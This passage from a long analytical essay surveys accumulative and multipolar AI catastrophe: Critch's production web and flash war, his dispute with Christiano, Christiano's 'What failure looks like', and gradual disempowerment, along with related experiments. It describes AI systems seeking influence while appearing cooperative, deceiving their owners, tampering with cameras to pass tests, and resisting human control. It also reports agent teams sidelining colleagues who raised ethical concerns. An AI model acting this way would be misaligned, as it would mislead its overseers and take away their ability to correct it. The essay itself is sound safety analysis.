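COVID-19 is good evidence that trouble spreads quickly, but not that the damage would be permanent, since the world recovered. The same connections that carried the virus also let scientists share data and companies ship vaccines. Kasirzadeh's argument needs a reason why such connections would do more to spread damage than to repair it.

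Recoverable harms can add up to an unrecoverable one, but only if they arrive faster than people can repair them. In a simple model with invented numbers, a society has 100 points of resilience and needs more than 50 to survive a major shock. AI-related harms remove 10 points a year, and its institutions restore 8. After 25 years it is down to 50, and a shock it could once have survived may destroy it. If its institutions could restore 10 points a year, the same harms would never accumulate.

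Kasirzadeh assumes that repair becomes harder as damage builds up, which would make the decline faster than in this model. Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects that she includes only feedback that makes things worse and leaves out the resistance people would probably organise. A society's fall below the threshold would count as existential only if the society could not rebuild, and the MISTER scenario gives no clear reason why the survivors could not.

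Kasirzadeh acknowledges that nobody yet knows how to set such thresholds or calculate the combined effect of many small harms. She writes that there is "no inherent reason" to find the accumulative hypothesis less plausible than the decisive one. That may be true, but it leaves the accumulative hypothesis without much positive evidence.

She proposes a network of bodies that each watch one sector and share what they find, as financial regulators do to look for risks to the whole banking system. She would combine this with central control over the most advanced AI, since separate regulators would be too slow to stop a superintelligence. Monitoring would be useful even if the hypothesis were wrong, because it would show whether damage was building up faster than institutions could repair it.

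*A Critique of The Precipice* recommends working directly on resilience by protecting supplies of food, water, medicine and energy and preserving the knowledge survivors would need to rebuild. This makes sense when probabilities are very uncertain, because the same stores would help after a nuclear war, a pandemic or a long blackout. Its proponents admit that the approach has drawbacks. It concentrates on saving enough people for humanity to recover, and so treats the deaths of many others as an acceptable loss, so they would combine it with efforts to prevent particular risks. It would also do little against a misaligned superintelligence that had taken control, because the superintelligence could stop survivors from rebuilding.

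## Multipolar failure and robust agent-agnostic processes

Kasirzadeh's scenario depends on a large shock to bring down a weakened society. Andrew Critch, who wrote the 2020 paper on existential safety with Krueger, described how humanity could die out without such a shock. In *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)* (2021), he imagined companies handing more and more decisions to AI because their competitors had done so. Each step makes sense to the people who take it, but together the steps cause humans to lose control of the economy. This is a multipolar failure, a catastrophe that several AI-enabled actors bring about together without any one of them taking over the world.

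### Robustness and agent-agnosticism

A robust agent-agnostic process (RAAP) continues despite disruptions and regardless of which agents carry out its steps. Critch's example is a group of people walking to a restaurant. The process is robust because if something distracts one walker, the rest keep going and the straggler hurries to catch up. It is agent-agnostic because it hardly matters who walks in front, since whoever is there picks the route and the others follow.

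Critch thought that aligning or shutting down one AI system or company might not stop a dangerous process, and might even be harder than changing the conditions that all the systems and companies work under. Similarly, someone who wants to keep one friend away from a restaurant may find it easier to persuade the whole group to eat elsewhere than to persuade that friend to leave the group.

Critch thought Zwetsloot and Dafoe's structural perspective was close to his own, but he put more emphasis on what keeps such a process going. He expected it to have a control loop, a mechanism that corrects deviations, as a thermostat does with temperature. In the production story, the control loop is competition. A company that automates slowly loses business, so it either copies its rivals or shrinks, and the economy becomes more automated either way. An analyst who understands the loop can predict this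 without knowing which company or profession will be automated first.

Critch didn't think every RAAP was harmful. For example, he endorsed a proposal for companies to compete to supply good regulation. He also advised against treating a RAAP as an agent with its own aims.

### The production web

In the first version of Critch's main story, technology companies sell software that can manage a firm's staff. Managers find it can do nearly all their work, and firms that don't use it fall behind. The most automated firms, in sectors such as construction and utilities, trade more and more with each other and with robot factories that can build almost anything. Eventually this "production web" needs nothing from outside companies, and within a few years almost all of its human workers have left with generous retirement packages.

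Each company's goal is roughly to maximise production, but its real objective is a mass of tuned parameters that nobody can read. People get plenty of cheap goods, which makes it hard to prove harm in court. By the time everyone agrees that the companies' goals are incompatible with human survival, people depend on the factories and can't shut them down. The companies then use up or destroy things that humans need but machines don't, such as farmland, drinking water and oxygen.

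Critch told the story four times, with different actors taking the main steps.

| Version | What starts it | How people lose oversight |
|---|---|---|
| 1a | Management software | Companies abandon banks for digital currencies, and auditors lose the paper trail |
| 1b | Coding software, which later produces management software | As in 1a |
| 1c | Management software | Banks automate to keep up. Countries with loose rules prosper, and stricter ones relax their rules or decline |
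| 1d | Automated organisations that trade in a new digital currency | Free houses and carefully chosen news keep the public happy, all within about a year |

The variations all end the same way. They explain clearly what "agent-agnostic" means, but they are weak evidence that a real process would be robust, since Critch chose every ending. Version 1c comes closest to an argument because governments try to intervene and fail because their countries are competing. Yet Critch also cited research showing that industries have sometimes raced to the top on safety, or to the middle. One commenter objected that the stories assume efficient markets, and said that big companies can stay inefficient for a long time and customers can turn against automation.

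### The flash war

Critch's second story takes minutes instead of years. Countries A and B each use AI to watch the other's weapons, and each promises to annihilate the other if attacked. In one version the system retaliates automatically, and in the other, human officers have public orders to retaliate when the system reports an attack. A's system malfunctions, and the war that follows kills everyone.

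Having humans control the button makes little difference here, because the officers get the same false report and have the same orders. Critch accepted that people could call this an accident and that more reliable detectors would help. But the malfunction is fatal only because each side answers threats with threats and neither has a way to de-escalate.

Payne (2026), in *AI Arms and Influence*, ran simulations with some of these features. Three language models (GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash) played the leaders of rival nuclear powers in 21 games. Both sides chose their moves at the same time, with options ranging from total surrender to all-out nuclear war. Occasionally the program replaced a model's choice with a more aggressive one, and only that model knew it was an accident.

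Players reached all-out nuclear war three times. Gemini chose it once. In the other two cases, GPT-5.2 had chosen a final nuclear warning or an expanded nuclear campaign, and the accident rule turned that choice into all-out war. No model ever chose any of the eight concessions on the list. So the accidents caused all-out war in games that were already close to it, much as in Critch's story.

The games also allow a rough test of agent-agnosticism. If only the situation mattered, it would make no difference which model was playing. The situation did push all three models towards escalation. At least one side issued nuclear threats or alerts in every game, and on a scale where all-out war is 1,000, GPT-5.2's median peak was 175 in games without a deadline and 900 in games with one. The choice of model also affected how far escalation went. Claude used tactical nuclear weapons in 86 per cent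 of its games but never reached all-out war.

The results are weak evidence about how often real wars would start this way. The accident rule could only make things worse, the players were trying to win a game, and Payne did not run the same games with people. Deadlines and scenarios also varied together, so Payne could not fully separate their effects.

### Two explanations and two remedies

Critch offered two explanations for an extinction caused by the production web. The agent-focused explanation is that many agents destroyed humanity together, each playing a significant part but none being mainly responsible. The natural remedy is to give every agent a strong preference against pushing humans aside or killing them. The agent-agnostic explanation is that pressure to produce gradually removed humans from control and then drove them extinct. The remedy is to reduce that pressure to a tolerable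 level and change how the agents interact so that they cooperate more and compete less.

He compared the explanations to chemistry and biology, which describe the same body in different ways, and thought people arguably needed both remedies. He also admitted that nobody had worked out how much competition would be tolerable.

Critch complained that few people who did technical work on AI and extinction also did technical work on groups of agents. He welcomed *Open Problems in Cooperative AI* (2020) as an exception. Dafoe wrote it with DeepMind researchers who had studied how several AI systems learn in a shared environment. Cooperative AI is research on how AI can help people and machines work together for mutual benefit. It fits Critch's second remedy because it concerns relations between agents as well as each agent's goals.

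### The dispute with Christiano

Christiano, whose own scenarios of AI failure had appeared in the 2020 survey, disagreed with Critch at length in the comments. Critch's side of the argument depends on four premises:

1. Companies will make AI serve them well enough to keep using it, because they have strong reasons to.
2. Competition will push owners to let their AI act faster and with fewer checks.
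3. Organisations that care only about growth will overtake those that also spend resources on human welfare.
4. Owners and governments will fail to agree on a slowdown.

If all four are true, humans could lose control even though each AI does roughly what its owner tells it to do.

Christiano doubted that the first premise fit the story. He asked at what point a company whose AI served its shareholders would act against them. Such a company would also automate, trade quickly and invest heavily, but its shareholders would still get the proceeds. If oxygen or food were running out, its AI would try as hard to secure them as it did to secure electricity for the factories. So companies that keep producing for its own sake until their owners die must have AI that is not trying to do what the owners want. Christiano calls this a failure of intent alignment, which can happen with a single AI and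 no competitors.

Critch answered with the second premise. He imagined an automated chief executive that meets regularly with its board to check that it is doing what they want. The meetings slow the company down, so the board tells it to hold fewer. The chief executive warns that its decisions will match their wishes less closely, and they tell it to go ahead anyway. Every board wishes the others would stop, but none can arrange it.

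He also treated alignment as a matter of degree. A system that is very nearly aligned may still cause disaster, because 0.9999 is close to 1 but 0.9999 multiplied by itself a million times is practically zero. That calculation assumes that errors build up uncorrected. It is far too pessimistic if owners can notice and reverse mistakes, so a lot depends on whether they keep that ability.

Christiano replied that this chief executive was a standard example of misalignment, because it keeps the board happy from day to day while moving further from what they really want. He argued that an AI that takes its owner's property and won't give it back when asked is misaligned, even if the owner agreed to fewer meetings. The dispute is partly about the word "aligned" and partly about what the machine would do, in particular whether it would explain the danger to the board and return control on request.

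Christiano also thought that caring about people would cost too little for the third premise to matter. He supposed that the world saves 99 per cent of its income and one careful group saves 95 per cent. He roughly estimated that the group's share of wealth would fall by about half by the time the economy had grown 10,000-fold. If the growth rate of wealth is proportional to the share of income saved, the group's wealth grows by a factor of 10,000^(0.95/0.99), or about 6,900, and its share falls by only 31 per cent. His estimate therefore overstated the loss, which favoured Critch's argument.

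Critch agreed that supporting humans would take few resources in the long run, but thought that ignoring human values would be a real advantage early on. He imagined two cultures that both want to preserve human values. In one, a subculture that cares mainly about efficiency takes over, and the other culture lets a similar subculture grow to keep up. The two subcultures then cooperate more easily than their parent cultures did, because their aims are simpler. Christiano asked why they would, since an American manufacturer that freely shared its methods with a Chinese one would lose to an American manufacturer that charged for them. Critch suggested that two monopolies might agree to charge each other less if both gained, but he gave no detailed mechanism, which is the weakest part of his case.

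Carl Shulman challenged the fourth premise. A few large governments and their allies account for much of the world economy and even more of its AI industry, so only a few parties would have to agree. Honest AI advisers would warn these governments' leaders that unregulated competition was about to kill them and everyone else. Shulman expected the leaders to hold back, as they have so far held back from using nuclear weapons on each other. He thought AI that reliably helped its users and did not lie to them would remove most of the risk.

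Critch remained worried that rivals would give up control in steps too small to alarm anybody. He estimated at least a 10 per cent chance that such a race would end in human extinction this century, and at most about a 3 per cent chance of a takeover by one dominant system. He did not explain how he reached either number. Shulman pointed out that a "robot rebellion" by software from several companies could still be a failure of alignment, so some of Critch's 10 per cent might fit Christiano's view instead.

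Another commenter described a possible flash war in which the AI systems sincerely serve their governments but are bad at judging military threats. Shulman doubted that leaders would hand nuclear weapons to systems that couldn't foresee the danger. Payne's later games give the commenter's scenario some support, since Gemini twice predicted that GPT-5.2 would hold back just before GPT-5.2 wiped it out.

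Rohin Shah thought the production web story required failures of both alignment and coordination, and wouldn't be very plausible if either were much better. His best guess was that technical researchers would do more good, at the margin, by working on intent alignment, but he thought it mattered more which subject a given person found interesting. Critch strongly agreed that personal interest mattered more. He wasn't asking Christiano to stop working on alignment, but he expected companies to pay for alignment research anyway and wanted more newcomers to work on the problems between companies and countries.

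### What would separate the two views

A disaster with badly aligned AI and fierce competition would fit both views. Investigators could tell them apart if each AI were honest with its owners, warned them, and returned control and resources when asked. If owners who understood the danger still carried on because their rivals did, and humans lost control as a result, Critch would be right. Christiano's view would do better if investigators kept finding AI that had misled its owners or held on to resources, and if fixing those systems removed the harm. An experimenter could test this on a small scale by separately varying how well aligned the agents are and how hard they compete.

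Existing experiments vary only one of these. *AI Organizations can be more effective but less aligned than individual agents* (Shen, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) compares teams of AI agents with single agents on 12 tasks. Ten were consulting jobs based on cases where US regulators had punished companies. Another was to recommend news articles when false stories got more views, and the last was to decide which hospital patients to treat for sepsis on a limited budget. With Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1, the teams did better commercially and worse ethically. Human raters who didn't know which consulting proposals came from teams also judged the teams' proposals less ethical. Shen and colleagues then repeated the tasks with the newer Opus 4.5. The table shows how far the teams fell short of single agents on ethics, on a scale from 0 to 1.

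| Task | Opus 4.1 | Opus 4.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Consulting | 0.483 | 0.045 |
| Sepsis treatment | 0.154 | 0.007 |
| News recommendation | 0.142 | 0.142 |

The first two rows favour Christiano, because a better model nearly closed the gap between behaviour alone and in a team. The third favours Critch, because the newer model behaved better in both settings but the gap stayed the same. OpenAI's models mostly showed no gap.

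The consulting teams behaved somewhat like the walkers on their way to the restaurant. When some agents raised ethical concerns or refused to take part, the others stopped emailing them and finished the proposal. This was a robust process on a small scale, and replacing one agent with a more scrupulous one might not have stopped it. But all the agents worked towards the same goal, so the experiment didn't test the effects of competition between owners.

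El and Zou (2025), in *Moloch's Bargain*, studied competition by having two small open-weight models write sales pitches, campaign messages and social media posts for simulated audiences, then training the models on the messages that won. Harmful content became more common in nine of ten combinations of model and type of harm, although the models had instructions to be truthful. The increases were often small. For example, false claims in one model's sales pitches rose from 2.28 to 2.60 per cent. The largest relative increase, 188.6 per cent, was in disinformation in one model's social media posts, which rose from 1.66 to 4.79 per cent. Disinformation in the other model's posts fell.

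Nobody trained these models to lie, so competition was the cause, as Critch would expect. But the training also left each model less honest when examined on its own, which Christiano would call misalignment. The experiment would support Critch's view more strongly if El and Zou had also rewarded honesty and found that sellers dropped the reward to keep up with their rivals.

*Emergent Misaligned Communication in Long-Horizon Multi-Agent LLM Commerce* (Li, 2026) studied agents that traded by email for different owners. A classifier labelled 12.6 per cent of the emails misaligned, and every one of the 20 runs contained some. An agent's odds of sending a misaligned email were 1.65 times as high after it had received one, and 1.58 times as high when it was short of stock. The first result looks like the start of a loop in which bad conduct spreads between agents, though the correlation does not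 prove that receiving a misaligned email caused an agent to send one.

Shared resources come closer to Christiano's question, because overuse hurts the owners too. In GovSim, a 2024 simulation, groups of language models shared a fishery, a pasture or a limit on pollution, and most groups ruined it even though they could have used it sustainably. *Draining the Energy Commons* (2026) reviews later experiments and reports that stronger reasoning does not reliably lead agents to cooperate. Capable models sometimes fail to coordinate even when they would lose nothing by it.

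Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2026), in *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems*, a report for the Australian government, doubt that voluntary restraint can protect a shared resource, because an organisation that tells its agents to hold back soon loses out to those that don't. Reid and colleagues also describe how a market can become unstable even when each agent does its job. When agents shop for insurance or energy, one seller's small price cut attracts them all at once, the seller raises its price to cope with the demand, and they all move to the next seller.

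In their evidence from real markets, margins rose by roughly 36 per cent in areas with two or three competitors after German petrol stations adopted pricing algorithms, although the algorithms had no explicit way to communicate. Reid and colleagues call this tacit collusion. Following *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (2025), by Lewis Hammond and others, they distinguish it from open collusion and from collusion through hidden signals. This is a clear case of systems that serve their owners and harm everyone else. It doesn't answer Christiano, though, because the stations' owners made more money.

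Many of Reid and colleagues' suggested controls act on the interactions between agents, as Critch's second remedy does. A marketplace could ration a shared resource, require a delay between an agent's decision and its trade, or pause trading when prices move together. Such controls are possible when one organisation runs all the agents or several accept common rules. On the open internet no central authority can impose them, and companies competing there would face the problem that Critch's boards couldn't solve. Reid and colleagues found that in mid-2026 organisations still rarely connected their agents to each other deliberately.

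## Gradual loss of human control

In Critch's production web, people lose control of the economy because competition pushes every company to automate. Two years earlier, in *What failure looks like* (2019), Christiano had described people losing control because their AI systems pursue the wrong goals. He wrote that an AI catastrophe would probably not involve one malicious machine that takes its makers by surprise. Instead, he described two ways things could go wrong, one slow and one fast, in a world where AI does much of the work and nobody has solved intent alignment.

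### Christiano's two stories

The slow story depends on some goals being easier to measure than others. Someone who wants Bob to vote for Alice can try many messages and see which ones work. Trial and error is much less useful for helping Bob decide whether Alice would create the kind of society he wants. Similarly, a police force can count reported crimes more easily than actual crimes. Machine learning can search a huge number of strategies for one that improves a score, so Christiano expected it to help people most with goals they can measure.

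This works well for a while, and people get richer. Eventually the easiest way to reduce complaints about the police is to stop people from complaining, and the easiest way to raise profits is to manipulate customers and regulators. Investors try to use their profits to change the world, but their advisers only convince them that they have succeeded. People notice some of these failures and choose better measures, but the system becomes too complicated for them to fix without AI, which pursues a measurable goal of its own. Countries that slow down fall behind. Christiano thought there might never be a moment when everyone agreed that something had gone wrong.

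In the fast story, AI systems seek influence. Training keeps whichever systems score well, and an influence-seeking system will try to score well because that is how it gets deployed and trusted. Christiano didn't know how often training would produce such systems. He was worried because many different goals would give an AI a reason to seek influence, a counting argument like the one Garfinkel had questioned. But he was also hopeful because developers change their systems gradually, so a system might learn roughly the right goals before it was clever enough to fake them.

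In this story, influence-seeking systems are useful and polite as long as that benefits them. Then a war, a natural disaster or a cyberattack makes some automated systems fail, and their failures set off others. Once the damage is too great for people to recover, the influence-seekers have nothing to gain from cooperating. Each one behaves like Bostrom's treacherous AI, but there are many of them, spread across the economy. Christiano also described a quieter version, in which a general gives an order and the automated army ignores it.

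### Who controls the weapons

Carl Shulman objected in the comments that Christiano had made both stories sound too gentle. A *Vox* journalist had read the slow story as one in which humans merely become irrelevant. Shulman pointed out that by this stage every effective army would consist of machines, so however events unfolded, AI would control military force and humanity could not fight back even if it united.

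Christiano agreed that he had described the end state badly and that a robot takeover would follow the slow story, perhaps within about a year. But he thought the important mistakes would come earlier, while people could still do something. He also thought that readers who pictured killer robots would underestimate how hard alignment is, because developers could probably train robots not to kill people, for example by rewarding actions that lead to videos human raters find acceptable. Shulman pointed out that Christiano himself had explained how an AI could pass such a test by tampering with the camera. Christiano replied that weaker AI systems would probably catch the early signs of tampering, at least for a long time.

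Shulman then questioned whether the slow scenario could last. If people had fairly well-aligned AI, they would use it to build better AI and undo the manipulation. If they had lost the power to do that, they would soon lose nearly everything else. He could imagine a mixed result, in which AI systems took over the United States and China while Japan kept control of its own AI and its robot army.

If Shulman is right, gradual loss of control is only a short stage before either recovery or an ordinary AI takeover. Anyone who considers it a separate danger has to explain why people would lose control even though their AI systems mostly do as they are told.

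### Gradual disempowerment

Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, tried to give such a reason. Krueger was one of their co-authors. Gradual disempowerment is the slow loss of human influence over the economy, culture and states as AI replaces human participation. It doesn't require a sudden jump in AI's abilities or any AI that plots against people. Kulveit and colleagues call an economy or a government "aligned" to the extent that it gives people what they want. Their argument consists of six claims:

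1. Economies, cultures and states serve people fairly well today, but nothing guarantees that they will continue to.
2. They do so partly because people steer them deliberately, for example by voting and shopping, and partly because they can't run without human labour and thought.
3. If AI replaces that labour and thought, both kinds of influence weaken, and the systems may drift away from what people want.
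4. Where these systems already reward harmful behaviour, AI will pursue the rewards more effectively than people do.
5. The systems affect each other, so drift in one makes drift in the others worse.
6. If the drift goes far enough, people will no longer be able to command resources or influence events, and may not even be able to keep themselves alive.

Most of what is new in the argument is its claim about dependence on human labour, which is hard to test because, as Kulveit and colleagues say, nobody has ever seen a society without this dependence. History gives the claim only partial support. Slave economies needed human labour and still treated the labourers terribly, so being needed does not protect people who can't refuse to work. Kulveit and colleagues acknowledge that past societies have seized property, revoked rights and committed genocide, but they argue that these societies still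 needed people and eventually collapsed if they failed to meet basic human needs. A society run by AI would not have this limit.

The claim about harmful rewards, which is essentially Christiano's slow story, is easier to accept because companies already test which content keeps people scrolling, and AI could run many more such tests. This argument shows that AI could make existing faults worse, but not that people would lose the ability to correct them.

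### The economy

In the United States, about 60 per cent of GDP goes to pay for labour, a share that has stayed fairly stable for over a century. When GDP is measured by spending instead of income, consumers account for about 70 per cent of it. People spend their wages on what they want, so companies have to please them to get that money. If AI did most of the work, wages would largely disappear and most households would have much less to spend.

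Earlier machines took over particular tasks, such as weaving or arithmetic, and people moved on to other work. AI might be able to do that other work too. Apart from the quality of its work, AI has the advantage that companies can copy an AI worker for the price of the computing power, and they don't have to pay it a minimum wage or contribute to its pension. Expectations could also speed up automation. If students stop training for jobs they think AI will take, and companies stop training beginners, there will be fewer skilled people and more reason to automate.

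Kulveit and colleagues distinguish relative from absolute disempowerment. In relative disempowerment, people may be richer than ever but control a shrinking share of the economy. In absolute disempowerment, they struggle to get what they need. An invented example shows how the first could lead to the second. Suppose the economy grows twentyfold, but the share of income that goes to people falls from 100 to 10 per cent, and the rest goes to AI systems that control their own money. People are now twice as rich. But there is no more land than before, and if people and AI systems spend the same fraction of their income on it, people can afford only a tenth of it. They would have less food than before unless each hectare produced at least ten times as much. AI might raise yields that much, so absolute disempowerment is possible but not certain.

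One objection is that even if wages fell to nothing, people would still decide what the economy produced if everyone owned shares in the companies that use AI. Kulveit and colleagues accept that owning capital could make people better off. But they cite Beren Millidge's argument that it would not preserve people's power, because England's landed aristocrats began the industrial revolution in a strong position and still lost out to entrepreneurs.

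This example is weaker than it looks, because the aristocrats' wealth was mostly in land, while a modern investor can own a small part of thousands of companies and will automatically buy into many of the new ones. Stronger replies are that many people own almost nothing, and that owners still have to control what they own, which Christiano's deceived investors do not. Property also depends on a government that protects it. Kulveit and colleagues cite the economists Anton Korinek and Joseph Stiglitz, who considered whether people might become too weak to defend their property rights. Ownership could therefore keep people powerful, but only if they keep their influence over the state.

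### States

Governments need their citizens to pay taxes, serve in the army and work as officials. The sociologist Charles Tilly argued that this need pushed states to become more responsive. A government has a reason to build schools if it wants skilled workers, and to give soldiers rights if it wants them motivated. Even a dictator needs police, who might refuse to shoot at a crowd. AI could eventually replace many of these taxpayers, police officers and officials.

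Kulveit and colleagues compare such a government to a "rentier state", which lives largely on outside income such as oil money. A rentier state has less need to tax its citizens, so they have less reason to take part in politics, and it can buy the loyalty of the army and the rich. In a 2025 essay series, Luke Drago and Rudolf Laine called AI's version of this problem the "intelligence curse", after the "resource curse" that afflicts many countries rich in oil or minerals. They argued that powerful people invest in everyone else largely because they profit from it, and will have little reason to continue once AI does the work. They expected companies to replace their most junior staff first and then work upwards. Their remedies include spreading AI widely enough to keep ordinary people economically useful.

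Norway avoided the resource curse. It was a democracy before it found oil and still is one, which suggests that good institutions can survive a change in where the government's money comes from if they are already in place. But Norwegians also kept working and paying taxes, and the government still needed them as soldiers and officials. AI could remove all of these ties at once, so Norway's success is only modestly reassuring.

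A formula from Korinek and Lee Lockwood shows how tax revenue could change. Irwin, Wu and Barez (2026), in *Position: Token Taxes Can Mitigate AI's Economic Risks*, use it to find the largest share of GDP that a government could raise by taxing labour:

maximum labour tax revenue / GDP = (1 − α) / (1 + ε(1 − α))

Here α is capital owners' share of income, and ε describes how much the taxable labour base responds to tax. If ε is 0.5 (an invented value) and 40 per cent of income goes to capital, the maximum is 0.6/1.3, or about 46 per cent of GDP. If 90 per cent goes to capital, it is 0.1/1.05, or less than 10 per cent.

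Irwin and colleagues propose a "token tax" to replace some of the lost revenue. The government would charge a percentage of the price of tokens, the pieces of text that a language model processes, at the point of sale. The tax could keep a government solvent, but it would not by itself make the government depend on its citizens again, because AI would still earn the money. Because only final customers would pay it, the government would have some reason to want citizens who could afford AI. Irwin and colleagues want governments to pass such taxes before they lose the incentive to, which fits Norway's experience.

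Governments could then pay everyone an income. Kulveit and colleagues object that this would only shift the problem, because people would depend even more on the state just as the state came to depend less on them. Workers today can threaten a government's revenue if it angers them, but people living on state payments would lose that power and would risk their income by angering the government.

Dependence on the state need not make people powerless while elections decide who runs it. Many pensioners live largely on state payments, and politicians still court them because they can vote. But soldiers, judges and officials enforce election results, and AI might replace them. A leader could exploit this deliberately, but Kulveit and colleagues' argument doesn't require anyone to do so.

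In their milder version, life under such a government could be pleasant, with less crime and petty corruption and better public services. People would still vote, but politicians would rely on AI to recommend new laws and interpret existing ones. In the extreme version, nobody could understand the law without an AI, officials would treat human judgement as a security risk, and the police would use AI to stop protests before they started.

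### Culture

Kulveit and colleagues argue that ideas and customs spread or die out much as species do. Some spread because they help people, as a good recipe does, and others because they exploit people's weaknesses. Until now, every idea has needed people to carry it on, so an ideology that destroyed its followers tended to disappear with them. If AI systems could also keep an ideology going, it could survive while doing far more harm to people.

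Their example of culture that AI helps to spread is "Sydney", a moody and sometimes manipulative character that emerged in Microsoft's Bing chatbot in early 2023. Users posted their conversations with it, newspapers wrote about it, and these texts became available as training data for other companies' models. Meta's Llama 3.1 405B would start behaving like Sydney after a few lines of prompting. This is a weak example of culture that no longer depends on people, because the harm was small and people did most of the spreading, but it shows how one model can pick up another's habits without anyone planning it.

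Kulveit and colleagues give the Indigenous peoples of North America as an example of relative disempowerment. In some ways their cultures are more expressive than ever, because artists have modern tools and can reach people far away, but they are marginal within the countries around them. Human culture might similarly flourish while AI systems produced most of the stories, news and conversation.

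Sahoo (2026), in *Memetic Capture*, calls cultural disempowerment "self-concealing" because culture shapes the preferences that people would use to judge it. People would notice losing their jobs, but if AI gradually changed what they valued, they might simply feel that they had changed their minds.

This could explain why nobody would object, but it also makes the claim hard to disprove, because both protest and silence would count as evidence for it. Values also change for good reasons, as they did when most people came to reject slavery. To tell such changes from a loss of control, researchers would need independent evidence, such as whether people still endorse a new value after learning how they came to hold it.

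### How each system weakens the others

Kulveit and colleagues argue that people can't count on the state to restrain companies, or on public opinion to restrain the state, because influence can also work the other way. The tobacco industry spent decades using its money to shape laws and public attitudes. An AI company could do the same, and the looser rules it won would bring in more money for lobbying.

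Using one system to repair another can also create a new weakness. If a government protected people from manipulative AI by deciding what AI could say to them, it would gain great power over what they believed. If voters had more direct power over the government, so would anyone who could manipulate them. The incentives to use AI are similar everywhere. Companies want profits, states want to keep up with their rivals, and some people in relationships with chatbots are already trying to make such relationships more respectable.

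Unlike Kasirzadeh's accumulative scenario, gradual disempowerment needs no shock, so it matters more whether people could stop it. The argument about connected systems shows only that checks and balances can fail. Kulveit and colleagues describe the links between systems as neutral towards human values, so they could also help people spread a successful repair from one system to others.

The final claim, that all this would be an existential catastrophe, depends partly on values. By Bostrom's definition, even a future in which people lived comfortably could count if they had permanently lost their say in it. Extinction would also require that people could no longer get the land, energy or food they need. Kulveit and colleagues think that is plausible but don't estimate its probability. They quote Critch, who in 2024 gave a 50 per cent chance that humanity would die out after gradually giving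 up control to human-level AI. That was far above the minimum probability he had given for the production web three years earlier.

### Whether advisers would warn people

Shulman expected people with fairly well-aligned AI to use it to reverse the damage. This is the strongest reason to think that gradual disempowerment would not last. Millions of people could ask an honest AI at the same time whether a new law would weaken democracy, get useful answers, and use the AI to help them organise. Kulveit and colleagues support part of this idea, and their remedies include AI delegates that would argue for people's interests and keep pace with AI-driven competition.

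Their main reply is that society as a whole could drift even if each AI did exactly what it was told. An honest adviser could warn a company about this, but the company would face the same problem as Critch's boards, since it would lose out if it alone kept its workers. The new element is that the people who might agree to slow down together are losing bargaining power, so an agreement that is possible early on might not be possible later.

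Kulveit and colleagues suggest requiring human oversight of critical decisions, restricting what AI systems can own, and taxing AI revenue to subsidise human participation. They expect such limits to be mostly stopgaps, because the more a limit costs companies, the harder they will try to get round it. Countries that accepted the limits might also end up poorer and weaker than those that didn't. Kulveit and colleagues say nobody has a concrete, plausible plan for stopping the process, but they think people could intervene.

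### Whether people would resist

Jedlička objects that gradual disempowerment, like Kasirzadeh's scenario, leaves out any feedback that would slow the decline. He expects conflict, because new technology has often caused it. In 1811 and 1812, English textile workers known as the Luddites smashed power looms, and in the 1830s farm workers destroyed threshing machines. More recently, American screenwriters went on strike over AI and other issues, and activists have gone on hunger strike outside AI companies. AI threatens many highly skilled workers, who may be better at organising than the Luddites were.

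Jedlička imagines two political camps. "AI-loyalists", whose jobs or investments depend on AI, would defend it, and people who had lost work or freedom because of it would oppose them. The conflict would also differ between countries. The European Union's tradition of social protection might reduce the harm, while the Chinese Communist Party could control both the technology and the public debate about it. He therefore expects many possible futures rather than one smooth decline. Fear of advanced AI might even cause a political upheaval, which he calls a "social singularity", before the AI exists.

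Jedlička's criticism is partly unfair to Kulveit and colleagues. They discuss strikes, boycotts, voting and revolution, and they explain why each might stop working. A strike has little force if the employer can replace the strikers with software, and a revolution is harder against automated police. But they give little attention to what people would do while companies and armies still needed them, which is when Jedlička's point matters most.

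The historical examples show that people resist, but mechanization continued. Jedlička accepts that the direct effects of the Luddites and the farm riots were often short-lived, and that failed uprisings can strengthen the people they were meant to overthrow. On his account, events could follow the gradual scenario for years before a revolt interrupted them. Resistance therefore makes a quiet, worldwide slide into powerlessness less likely, but the examples don't show that people would win.

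### Evidence from conversations with AI

In *Who's in Charge?* (2026), Sharma, McCain and colleagues looked for signs that AI was already weakening people's control over their own lives. Sharma and McCain worked at Anthropic, whose chatbot, Claude, they studied, and two of their co-authors had also written *Gradual Disempowerment*. The team used AI models to classify 1.5 million Claude conversations from 12 to 19 December 2025, so that nobody had to read them. In a validation test, more than 95 per cent of the main model's ratings were within one step of a human's on a four-step scale.

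Sharma and colleagues looked for conversations in which the AI might distort the user's beliefs, make moral judgements for them, or take over decisions that should reflect their own values. The most common severe risk was that of distorted beliefs, but it appeared in only 0.076 per cent of conversations, or about 1,100 of the 1.5 million. In some of these, the AI confirmed a user's belief that the government or their family was spying on them.

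About 8 per cent of conversations about relationships and lifestyle had at least moderate potential for one of the three problems, compared with less than 1 per cent of those about software.

Actual harm was harder to see, because people rarely return to a chatbot to report what happened next. Sharma and colleagues found signs that users had adopted distorted beliefs in 0.048 per cent of conversations. In another 0.018 per cent, users seemed to have acted against their own values, for example by sending a message the AI had written and then regretting it. These are probably underestimates. Even a very low rate can affect many people, since a chatbot with 100 million conversations a day would have about 76,000 with severe potential to distort beliefs.

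To look for a trend, they examined more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated between late 2024 and late 2025. The share with at least moderate potential for harm rose, particularly from about June 2025. New Claude models released shortly before may have contributed, but users may also have become more willing to discuss personal problems, or different people may have started leaving ratings. It isn't clear from the data which of these caused the rise.

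Users rated the potentially harmful conversations higher than average. Ratings were much lower when users showed signs of regretting what they had done, but users who had adopted false beliefs still rated their conversations highly. This is a problem for Shulman's hope about advisers, because training AI on such ratings might produce advisers that tell people what they want to hear. Sharma and colleagues tested one of the models that Anthropic uses to score Claude's answers during training, with 360 invented prompts designed to provoke bad advice. Choosing the answers it scored highest neither increased nor reduced the rate of bad advice by much.

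The study covers one company's chatbot and judges each conversation separately. More importantly, it doesn't measure the loss of jobs and influence over government that Kulveit and colleagues fear. A person could get excellent advice from Claude and still lose both, or be misled by Claude and keep both. Sharma and colleagues suggest one connection between the two problems. If teams of people and AI outcompete people working alone, and the people in those teams let the AI make the value judgements, more and more important work will reflect values that nobody chose. Their data don't show whether this is happening.

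### Evidence from jobs

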